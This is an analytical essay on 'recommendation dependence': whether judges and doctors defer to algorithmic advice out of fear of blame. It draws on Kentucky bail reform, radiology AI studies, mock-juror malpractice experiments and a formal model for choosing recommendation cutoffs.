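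Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. For every 10-point increase in that share, the response was 3.8 points smaller, about a quarter of the average effect. Albright tried to explain this with the judges' race, gender and experience, how competitive their elections were, and local population and crime rates, but the pattern remained. She suggests that a recommendation may protect judges from blame less in some counties than in others. If the public is quicker to blame a judge for releasing a Black defendant, c_II would remain high even after lenient advice. But the slides don't measure public blame directly, and judges may have differed in other ways. The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the analysis by race, so these findings are more provisional than the main result.

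### Why few more defendants went home

More defendants received lenient bail after the law, but the number released from jail did not rise by as much. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

The two results are compatible because some defendants who face money bail pay it and get out. Before the law, about 31 per cent of lower-risk defendants received lenient bail and 63 per cent got out, so in every 100 defendants, roughly 32 of the 69 who faced money bail, or 46 per cent, must have got out. Suppose judges then gave lenient bail to 15 more defendants in every 100, chosen at random from those who would have faced money bail. About 8 of those 15 would otherwise have stayed in jail, so the release rate should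 have risen by about 8 points. It rose by half that. The two studies use different samples, so the comparison is rough, but judges may have given lenient bail mainly to people who would have paid money bail anyway, which would have let them follow the recommendation without taking much more risk.

The rise in release without money bail also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that it was 13 points in the first months. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that by 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared and changes in the law had given judges more freedom to ignore the advice. Stevenson and Doleac found that the overall release rate fell below its earlier level within a couple of years.

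The recommendation may still have been working. Once police were issuing citations for many minor offences, the people they still arrested may have faced more serious charges, which could have lowered the average release rate. Judges may also have found that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped. Albright cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Her own data can't settle the question because they end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced its scoring tool with the PSA.

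Judges also differed widely. Some released more than 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge released only 37 per cent this way, rejecting the recommendation almost two thirds of the time. For most judges in most cases, any protection from blame that the law provided was too weak to outweigh their reasons for requiring money bail.

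Stevenson and Doleac found an even weaker response in Virginia, where the legislature wanted the least risky 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders to avoid prison or jail, or at least to get a lighter sentence. Judges began receiving risk assessments statewide in 2002. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter sentence than the guidelines recommended went from 34 to 33 per cent. The median judge gave a lighter sentence to about 40 per cent of the offenders the tool recommended for one. But judges may have become more lenient towards low-risk offenders and stricter with others, which could leave the overall rate unchanged.

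Stevenson and Doleac think the way states choose judges helps explain these results. Kentucky's judges have to win elections and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment, so judges in both states have reason to avoid seeming soft on crime. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after the state introduced risk assessment. New Jersey made other changes to its bail system at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how judges get their jobs.

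Kentucky also took some decisions away from judges by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme reduced total hours in detention by 43 per cent. It increased missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. For this group, judges' caution had kept many people in jail while reducing misconduct only slightly. Whether that caution was excessive depends on how much a missed court date matters compared with time in jail.

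### Immigration detention and miscalculated sentences

Judges in Kentucky became more lenient after the legislature added a lenient recommendation to the risk scores. Hausman's study found that release rates fell by half after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed a lenient recommendation from its algorithm. Officers may have released fewer people because they could no longer point to the algorithm's advice to defend a release.

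But the algorithm's predictions changed too, and the officers worked for the agency that changed the advice. An officer could reasonably have taken the change as an instruction to release fewer people. Judges are more independent of a legislature than immigration officers are of their agency, so even an estimate that isolated the effect might not apply to courts.

Errors in calculating recommended sentences provide a cleaner change in the advice judges receive. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied Maryland, where about one in ten sentencing guideline worksheets contained an error that could make the recommended sentence too high or too low.

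The effect of the errors depended on the type of offence. In drug cases, a mistaken recommendation changed sentences by about half as much as one would expect from the ordinary relationship between recommendations and sentences. The other half of that relationship presumably exists because judges and the guidelines both treat more serious cases more harshly. In violent cases, judges responded more to recommendations that were too low than to those that were too high. In property cases, the researchers found no effect.

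Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges had enough experience of property cases that they did not need the guidelines. This supports an explanation based on beliefs, because a judge who feared departing from a recommendation should have felt some of that fear in property cases too. The result for violent offences better fits the explanation that judges use recommendations as cover. A judge may have to publicly defend a lenient sentence for a violent offender, and a low recommendation would help her do so. The result could also mean that judges were already inclined to be lenient in these cases and took the opportunity when the worksheet allowed it.

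### A randomised trial in Dane County

The studies so far rely on changes that legislators or agencies made, or on accidents. In the Dane County trial, researchers used random assignment instead, giving the judge the PSA scores and a bail recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Case numbers are unrelated to how dangerous a defendant is, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They found tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared the judge's errors with and without the recommendation and found no improvement in the accuracy of her cash bail decisions. They also found that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the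 judge.

This can still be consistent with Albright's finding, because the trial measured the combined effect of the score and the recommendation, while she tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. A better estimate of risk can improve a judge's decisions while a shift in the judge's threshold makes them worse, and the two effects can cancel out.

In an invented example, a judge normally counts a needless detention as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 3. Without an algorithm, 40 defendants look the same to her, each with a 20 per cent risk, and she releases them all. She puts the risk of 10 other defendants at 50 per cent and detains them. She then learns from the score that 10 of the first 40 have a risk of 50 per cent and the other 30 only 10 per cent, so she detains those 10. But the algorithm also recommends releasing the 10 defendants she would have detained. She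 has private information about them and still puts their risk at 50 per cent, but an extra penalty of 4 for needlessly detaining someone against the algorithm's advice puts her threshold for detention at 62.5 per cent, so she releases them.

| Defendants | Without the algorithm | Expected loss | With the algorithm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 whose scores reveal a 50% risk | release | 15 | detain | 5 |
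| 30 whose scores reveal a 10% risk | release | 9 | release | 9 |
| 10 whom the judge puts at 50% despite lenient advice | detain | 5 | release | 15 |
| Total | 10 detained | 29 | 10 detained | 29 |

The judge detains 10 people in both situations, and her errors do the same total harm. A trial that compared only the totals would find no effect from the algorithm, even though it changed 20 of the 50 decisions. The score without the recommendation would have reduced the expected loss to 19.

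We don't know whether anything like this happened in Dane County. The judge may have paid little attention to the PSA, or it may have added little to what she already knew. A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by giving judges nothing in some cases, only the scores in others, and both the scores and a recommendation in the rest. The Dane County results also come from only one judge. In Kentucky, some judges followed the lenient advice more than 70 per cent of the time and others almost never did, so the result of a single-judge trial there would have depended heavily on which judge took part.

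### What judges look at

Recordings of Kentucky's bail calls give some idea of what judges know when they decide. In 2019, Albright listened to the eight calls on the state's pretrial website. The officers gave the defendant's name and age, information about the risk score, a list of charges and the police report's account of the incident. They did not mention race, but a name could suggest it, and judges' forms recorded it during the years Albright studied.

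Judges' decisions suggest that they knew little about the exact score. Lenient bail became less common as scores rose from 0 to 5, but was about equally common at every score from 6 to 13. Albright thinks that judges could easily recognise a defendant with almost no record, but couldn't tell a score of 6 from one of 13 after a short conversation about several risk factors. If so, many judges had little private information they could use to second-guess the label "moderate".

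Interviews suggest that judges sometimes ignore risk scores altogether. For a 2023 study, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment tool for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly disregarded it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this more to how the courts worked than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had their own habits about background reports on offenders, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and judges received its results in an unhelpful form.

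If Dane County's judge felt the same way about the PSA, neither her beliefs nor her threshold would have changed, and that would be enough to explain the weak result. Interviews are less useful for detecting fear of blame, because judges may not want to tell a researcher that they kept someone in jail to protect themselves.

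## Evidence from medicine

Malpractice law is a likely source of the deviation penalty in medicine, because a doctor who sends a patient home against an algorithm's advice may have to defend that decision in front of a jury. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, though releasing the wrong defendant can damage their reputations.

### Malpractice and the algorithm's record

Courts judge a doctor's conduct against accepted practice. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts ask what a reasonable and prudent physician would have done in similar circumstances, allowing for specialty, training and resources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that using AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. But once a doctor has the algorithm's output, she may be liable for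 a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that legal commentators also worry that if AI becomes part of the standard of care, doctors may face liability for ignoring it and feel pressure to defer to it.

Under this standard, a doctor can overrule an algorithm without being negligent. Doing so risks a penalty only if a jury finds out and holds it against the doctor. Keeping the algorithm's output on file makes the jury more likely to find out, which raises q in the earlier formula for blame. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings on the images in their archives, so a patient's lawyer could show a jury exactly what the software had marked.

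Doctors are also more likely to be sued for missing a danger than for ordering an unnecessary test. Health Imaging, a trade news site, cites a 2019 Medscape report that ranked radiology sixth among the specialties most likely to face a lawsuit, with most cases arising from a failed or delayed diagnosis. A patient who had an unnecessary scan and went home healthy has few grounds to sue. Malpractice liability should therefore produce a sizeable Delta_II, the penalty for missed danger, and a Delta_I close to zero.

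In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That fear exists without any algorithm, so it bears on c_II rather than on the deviation penalty. The interviews in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* bear more directly on the penalty. Physicians were wary of the legal risk they would run if their own assessment differed from an AI recommendation, for example after a suicide-risk tool had flagged a patient.

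Doctors disagree about whether following the algorithm would protect them. In a European Society of Radiology survey, also cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility if an AI system caused harm, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A doctor who expects to carry all the responsibility is not protected by following the advice, but she can still fear being penalised for rejecting it.

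### From a high score to an unnecessary test

Suppose a man of 46 comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Software reads his record, which lists smoking and diabetes, and displays a 6 per cent chance of a heart attack with the words "High risk: consider testing". His doctor, Dr Clarke, knows three things that aren't in his record: he spent yesterday moving furniture, the pain returns when she presses on his ribs, and another hospital tested his heart last week and found nothing wrong. Taking the score into account, she puts his risk at 1.5 per cent.

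Missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so the ratio of three to one used for judges would be too low here. Suppose Dr Clarke considers a missed heart attack 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Her threshold for testing is then 1/50, or 2 per cent. The man's risk is 1.5 per cent, so sending him home has an expected loss of 0.015 × 49, or about 0.74, and testing him has one of 0.985. She therefore thinks the test is unnecessary.

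She then imagines being sued. If the man has a heart attack at home, his chart will show that she discharged a patient the software had labelled high risk. Suppose this makes the error feel 50 per cent worse, so that she weighs it at 73.5 instead of 49. Her threshold falls to 1/74.5, or about 1.3 per cent, and the expected loss she perceives from sending him home is now about 1.10, so she orders the test.

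It will probably come back normal, and the hospital's records will show that the doctor followed the advice. But under the original loss values, the expected loss rose from about 0.74 to 0.985, and her knowledge of the furniture, the ribs and last week's test did not affect what she did.

### What mock jurors think of a missed brain bleed

Whether Dr Clarke is right to be afraid depends partly on how jurors would treat her. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

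The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first left out AI. In the others, the radiologist had used an AI system that had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the system's error rate. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
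| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found the bleed, error rate given | 49% |

Some of the exact figures come from AZmed, a company that sells AI software for radiology, but they match Brown University's rounded figures where both give a number. In the chest case, AZmed reports that 78.7 per cent of jurors held the radiologist liable when the AI had found the abnormality and 63.5 per cent when it had not.

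If the five groups were equal in size, each had at most about 270 people. In groups of that size, chance could not easily explain a rise from 56 to 73 per cent, but it could explain a fall from 56 to 50 per cent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that jurors punish a radiologist for missing what the AI found than that they excuse her when the AI also missed it.

The rise also gives a rough idea of how large a deviation penalty might be. Suppose that Dr Clarke's whole loss from a missed heart attack came from the chance of losing a lawsuit, and that jurors would treat her as they treated this radiologist. Her loss would increase by 30 per cent (73/56), from 49 to about 64, and her threshold would fall from 2 per cent to about 1.54 per cent. That is just above her estimate for the man with chest pain, so she would send him home after all. She would order unnecessary tests only for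 patients whose risk she puts between 1.54 and 2 per cent. The true effect could be smaller, because doctors also care about missed heart attacks for reasons unrelated to juries, or larger, if a recorded warning makes patients more likely to sue.

The jurors may have been punishing carelessness rather than disobedience. If software found the bleed, a juror might conclude that it was easy to see and that the radiologist should have caught it. The patient's lawyer could then hurt her defense just as much by running the software on the scan after the lawsuit began, and having received the recommendation would not add to her liability. The experiment can't separate these explanations because in every version that included the AI, it was part of the radiologist's work.

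Telling jurors the AI's error rates had a large effect. When the AI had found the bleed, jurors who were told that half of the scans it flagged had no bleed (a false discovery rate of 50 per cent) were no harder on the radiologist than jurors who had heard nothing about AI. Bernstein thinks that people otherwise assume AI "gets everything perfect". But a warning that is wrong half the time can still be useful. If 5 in 100 scans show a bleed, a flag raises the chance of one tenfold, from 5 to 50 per cent. Jurors who hear only how often the warnings are wrong may therefore excuse a radiologist who should have looked again.

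When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors sided with the patient only a third of the time if they learned its false omission rate, the share of the scans it cleared that did show a bleed. If that rate was low, they may have thought that a bleed such a reliable system missed must have been hard to see.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues then examined whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how jurors see the same mistake. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier preprint of the study, reports 282 participants. In the case they considered, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it alone first and then again with the AI's result.

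Nearly 75 per cent of the mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the images once, compared with 53 per cent when she read them twice. In both versions she rejected the same correct warning, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. So jurors seem to consider how carefully the doctor appears to have assessed the case, as well as whether she went against the advice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

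A radiologist who knew about this result could reduce her exposure by reading every scan twice, without following the AI more often. That takes time and may have other drawbacks. In the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output rarely changed it afterwards.

### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) examines liability for treatment decisions made with AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed each member of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The decision harmed the patient in every scenario, and participants judged whether the physician was liable.

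| | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended nonstandard care |
|---|---|---|
| Physician accepted | standard care, with the advice | nonstandard care, with the advice |
| Physician rejected | nonstandard care, against the advice | standard care, against the advice |

Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it. Giving standard care did not protect physicians who had rejected advice to give nonstandard care.

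A later study, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, replicated this with American laypeople and explained it with the Follow Both Model, in which people consider a decision more reasonable if it matches standard care, and each match, with standard care or with the AI's advice, adds to how reasonable it seems. If each match is worth one point, a physician who accepts advice to give standard care gets two points, and one who rejects it gets none. When the advice is to give nonstandard care, the physician gets one point either way, for following the AI or for following the standard. This fits the finding that accepting or rejecting such advice made no significant difference.

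The most important comparison for recommendation dependence runs diagonally across the table. Two physicians both give standard care and both patients come to harm, but one physician follows the AI's advice and the other goes against it. If people rate the second physician's decision as less reasonable, as the Follow Both Model implies, the recommendation has changed how harshly they judge the same treatment with the same outcome. The comparison within the first column mixes two effects, because the physician who goes against the AI also departs from standard care.

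The later study also tested German physicians. They were more lenient than the laypeople overall, but the AI's recommendation influenced them more. Doctors' opinions matter in real cases because courts ask expert witnesses what a competent doctor would have done. If those experts give more weight to the AI than jurors do, a doctor has more reason to fear overruling it than an experiment on jurors alone would suggest.

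All these participants judged short written cases without hearing from lawyers or discussing a verdict with other jurors. None of the cases involved a doctor who ordered an unnecessary test against an AI's advice, so the experiments measure Delta_II at best and do not measure Delta_I.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. These are claims and complaints, not court rulings. A claim could also concern a doctor who followed an algorithm's bad advice rather than one who ignored its good advice, which would discourage other doctors from following the algorithm.

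### Probabilities and decisions from 227 radiologists

Experiments on jurors show how much blame a doctor might face, but not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it. Testing that requires both a probability estimate and a decision from the doctor for each case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected both from 227 professional radiologists. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

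The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, which had only the X-ray, gave a probability for each possible finding and recommended no action. The radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored the radiologists' answers against the averaged judgement of five chest specialists.

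The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

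Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes in how the radiologists combined information. To describe them, they use a formula for the odds that a radiologist gives to a finding after seeing the AI's prediction:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. If radiologists combined everything correctly, b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on their own reading) would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by 4. The correct answer is 50 per cent, but with these estimates she would say about 30 per cent.

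The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 30 per cent, and the AI also predicts 30 per cent. If the AI's prediction is based only on that shadow, she should stay at 30 per cent. If she instead treats it as new evidence, giving it full weight would multiply her odds by almost 4. Even with the low weight she gives it, her estimate rises to about 40 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in the data, where AI predictions between 20 and 60 per cent raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

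The answers also show the probabilities at which radiologists began to recommend follow-up. From these, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that, at the median, radiologists considered an unnecessary follow-up about half as bad as a missed finding. This implies a threshold of about 33 per cent for recommending follow-up. The estimates varied widely, and the middle half implied thresholds between about 21 and 56 per cent.

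At a threshold of 33 per cent, the radiologist who counted the shadow twice would recommend follow-up after a prediction that gave her no new information. Her threshold hasn't changed, though someone who saw only her decisions might think she was afraid to ignore the AI. The radiologist who estimated 30 per cent when she should have estimated 50 would make the opposite mistake and not recommend follow-up.

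The paper does not test whether the threshold itself moved when radiologists saw AI predictions. The equation used to estimate the costs predicts each follow-up decision from the stated probability, the type of finding and the individual radiologist. It has no term for whether the radiologist saw the AI's prediction, so it produces one threshold per radiologist and type of finding, averaged over cases with and without AI. The same data could be used to test for a shift. If radiologists feared ignoring a warning, they should recommend follow-up at lower stated probabilities after a high AI prediction than when they saw no prediction.

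Agarwal and colleagues examined whether radiologists revise their estimates only upwards, perhaps because liability makes them reluctant to rule anything out. They found that radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But this result is about beliefs, and a radiologist who lowers her estimate to 25 per cent can still recommend follow-up to protect herself.

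The experiment is a weak test of malpractice fears because the patients' real doctors had treated them long before and the participants could not be sued. The only incentive for accuracy was a chance for some participants to win $120. Any shift in the threshold would more likely reflect loss aversion or private regret than fear of a lawsuit.

### Why clinicians override most alerts

Doctors dismiss many automated warnings every day, which suggests that they are not afraid to go against an algorithm. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that may harm the patient.

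Whether this counts against a deviation penalty depends on how often the alerts are right. Suppose the costs are the same as for judges, 1 for needless caution and 3 for missed danger, and an alert is right 5 per cent of the time. A doctor who knows nothing else about the patient should override it, because 5 per cent is well below her threshold of 25 per cent. She would obey only if Delta_II exceeded 16, more than five times the ordinary cost of a missed danger, so she could feel a large penalty and still override every such alert. If the alert is right 20 per cent of the time, a Delta_II of just over 1 is enough to make her obey. Overriding alerts that are right this often would be much better evidence that the penalty is small.

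Even then, the doctor may not have read the alert. A doctor who closes each alert as soon as it appears has changed neither her belief nor her threshold, and her behaviour doesn't show what she would do if she read it. Researchers would need to compare accurate and inaccurate alerts that doctors are known to have read. If the penalty for overriding an alert were small, doctors would follow accurate alerts only as far as the evidence justified, whereas a large penalty would also make them follow alerts they believed to be wrong.

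Frequent overriding may also remove the penalty. Courts judge doctors against customary practice, so a doctor who dismisses an alert that everyone else in the hospital dismisses is following custom. Habit may also weaken regret, as in Kahneman and Miller's hitchhiker study, because a doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten departs from her habit when she follows one. The penalty could therefore be small for today's drug alerts and larger for an accurate tool that most doctors follow.

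Interviews about chest X-ray software in England's health service give some support to this. According to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They noted that they had the patient's history and earlier images, while the software assessed only one X-ray. They also came to believe that liability would be no more of a problem than before. Patients and other service users, however, expected the public to become less tolerant of errors as confidence in the software grew. The radiologists were describing their own behaviour, and a radiologist who orders an extra scan out of caution may not think of it as deferring to the software.

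### Risk scores in everyday practice

Studies of real patients avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but the algorithm usually provides new information and new advice at the same time. In a 2025 study of Germany's breast-screening programme, Nora Eisemann and colleagues compared about 260,000 women whose radiologists used AI with about 200,000 whose radiologists did not. The software labelled some scans as normal and issued a warning if a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious.

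Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, and accepted only around a quarter of the software's roughly 4,000 warnings. The lower recall rate doesn't rule out a fear of ignoring warnings, which should have increased recalls, because the "normal" labels could have reduced them at the same time, either by reassuring radiologists or by giving them a defence if they missed a cancer. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed.

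Advice can also reduce testing. In a 2015 trial, Simon Mahler and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients with chest pain to usual care or to the HEART Pathway, which combines a risk score with repeated blood tests and recommends early discharge for patients at low risk. Within 30 days, 57 per cent of patients in the pathway group had further heart tests, compared with 69 per cent under usual care. Early discharges were more common with the pathway, at 40 per cent compared with 18 per cent. Doctors may have learned that their patients were safer than they had thought, and may also have felt protected by an official pathway that recommended discharge. The trial introduced the score, the blood tests and the recommendation together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

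Kentucky's bail reform comes closer to a clean test of a deviation penalty than any of these medical studies. The red triangle in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment is the nearest equivalent, but no animal's treatment depended on the answers. Agarwal and colleagues measured beliefs and decisions separately but didn't change any recommendation, and the mock-juror experiments measured blame without observing doctors' decisions. A deviation penalty in medicine is plausible, but nobody has isolated its effect on the care of real patients.

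A hospital could run a better experiment at little cost. Its software would show every emergency doctor the patient's risk score and add the words "test recommended" if the score was above a cutoff, chosen at random for each patient as either 3 or 5 per cent. The recommendation would then appear for about half of the patients with a score of 4 per cent. If the doctors knew that the cutoff was random, they would learn nothing about the patient from the recommendation. The doctors would also have to enter their own estimate of the risk before deciding whether to order the test.

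## Changing when the algorithm recommends caution

A hospital whose software displays "test recommended" has to choose the score at which that message appears. If doctors follow the recommendation too often, a different cutoff might lead to better decisions. But even when doctors aren't afraid to go against the advice, the best cutoff usually differs from the one the algorithm would use if it made the decisions itself.

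### Why good advice differs from a good decision

In the uniform example, a defendant will offend if the judge's signal H and the machine's signal M add up to at least 1, and missing a danger is three times as bad as needless caution. A machine deciding alone would put his risk at M and detain him if M was above 0.25. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the machine instead advises a judge, the best cutoff for recommending detention is 0.50 when there are no deviation penalties. They use this example to prove Proposition 6, that the best recommendation generally differs from the best decision.

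This is because advice matters only when it changes what the judge does. Suppose the cutoff is 0.25 and the judge knows it. She releases defendants with H up to 0.1875 after advice to detain and up to 0.8125 after advice to release, so the advice changes her decision only when H is between those numbers. A defendant with M of exactly 0.25 will offend if H is at least 0.75, which covers a tenth of that range. The risk among such defendants whose release depends on the advice is therefore 10 per cent, and the machine should recommend releasing them. A machine deciding alone would also have to account for defendants with H close to 1, but here the judge detains them whatever it recommends.

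When the machine's cutoff is 0.50, the judge's cutoffs are 0.125 and 0.625. If M is exactly 0.50, a quarter of the defendants between the judge's two cutoffs will offend. This equals the 25 per cent threshold, so the designer has no reason to move the machine's cutoff. The expected loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.2344 when the machine recommends the decision it would make on its own.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they report results. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro 2021) contrasts the classical model of statistics, in which the report directly determines the payoff, with one in which readers respond to the report according to their own beliefs and aims. If a trial of a medicine that cannot do harm happens to produce a slightly negative estimate of its benefit, a researcher who had to act on that estimate would treat the benefit as zero. But readers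 who want to combine the trial with others would be better off with the negative number, because rounding it up to zero discards information.

The gap between advice and decisions can be much larger when one decision leads to another. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies people who follow a recommended plan some of the time and otherwise do what they usually do. It proves that even rare departures from the plan can make the results arbitrarily worse than either the plan or the usual practice alone.

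Suppose an algorithm recommends a strong drug followed by daily blood tests, which has a loss of 1. Doctors usually prescribe a weaker drug without tests, which has a loss of 2. The strong drug without tests is dangerous and has a loss of 100. If a doctor follows the algorithm 90 per cent of the time at each step, she gives the strong drug and then skips the tests in 9 per cent of cases. Her expected loss is about 10, five times that of her usual practice. The algorithm should therefore recommend the weaker drug, even though it would choose the strong drug with tests if it controlled both steps.

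Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a field experiment by Jiankun Sun and colleagues at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. The researchers changed the recommendation for orders where workers were likely to overrule it. Workers then departed from the advice 19.3 per cent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Adapting advice to people's behaviour can therefore work in practice, but these workers had been following the original advice too little rather than too much.

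### How the judge responds to a new cutoff

To extend their results beyond the uniform example, McLaughlin and Spiess make three assumptions:

- **Independence.** Once we know the facts that the judge and the machine share, the private signal of one tells us nothing about the private signal of the other.
- **A single number.** All of the judge's private information can be summarised in one number, and so can the machine's.
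- **Monotonicity.** A higher number for either always means a higher risk, whatever the other's number is.

These are substantial restrictions. For instance, a radiologist and an AI system do not have independent signals when they examine the same X-ray. Monotonicity can also fail. A judge may be reassured to hear that a defendant has moved in with his brother, but the move suggests a higher risk if the machine's records link the brother to the defendant's earlier offences.

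Under these assumptions, the judge can decide by comparing her own estimate of the risk, before she takes the advice into account, with a threshold that depends on the advice (Proposition 3). The threshold is at least p* after advice to release and at most p* after advice to detain (Proposition 4). These thresholds differ from p_risky and p_safe, which apply to her estimate after she has taken the advice into account. In the uniform example her own estimate is H, so the thresholds are the cutoffs of 0.625 after advice to release and 0.125 after advice to detain.

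Proposition 5 describes how the two thresholds move. Penalties push them apart, as before, but a rise in the machine's cutoff lowers both. In the uniform example, with a machine cutoff of m and no penalty for needless caution, they are

after advice to release: 1 − 0.75 × m

after advice to detain: (1 − m) / (4 + Delta_II)

Both expressions get smaller as m grows, so the judge becomes more cautious after either recommendation. When the cutoff rises, the safest defendants in the "detain" group move to the "release" group, where they are riskier than the rest, so the average risk rises in both groups. (A figure caption in the January 2024 version of the paper gives the opposite direction, but the formulas, Proposition 5 and the discussion of the figure all match the direction described here.)

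The judge may still release more people overall, because she gets advice to release more often. If Delta_II is so large that she always follows advice to detain, raising the machine's cutoff from 0.50 to 0.571 lowers her threshold after advice to release from 0.625 to 0.571. Even so, the share of defendants she releases rises from 31 to 33 per cent.

### Giving the distorting advice less often

If judges are too reluctant to go against advice to detain, the designer can give that advice less often. This is the idea behind Proposition 7, which states that the best cutoff rises with Delta_II and falls with Delta_I when both penalties are small. The proposition also assumes, among other things, that the signals vary continuously and that there is only one best cutoff without penalties.

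The uniform example allows an exact calculation for penalties of any size. The designer's expected loss is

a × m² + b × (1 − m)²

where the first term comes from cases with advice to release and the second from cases with advice to detain. Without penalties, a and b are both 0.375. A penalty for needless caution increases a, and a penalty for missed danger increases b. The loss is lowest when

m = b / (a + b)

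With Delta_II = 4, b is 0.40625 and the best cutoff is 0.40625/0.78125, or 0.52.

| Penalties | Best cutoff | Loss with cutoff at 0.50 | Loss with best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Delta_II = 4 | 0.52 | 0.1953 | 0.1950 |
| Delta_II without limit | 0.571 | 0.2188 | 0.2143 |
| Delta_I = 4 | 0.364 | 0.2578 | 0.2386 |
| Delta_I without limit | 0.20 | 0.4688 | 0.3000 |
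| Both without limit | 0.25 | 0.5000 | 0.3750 |

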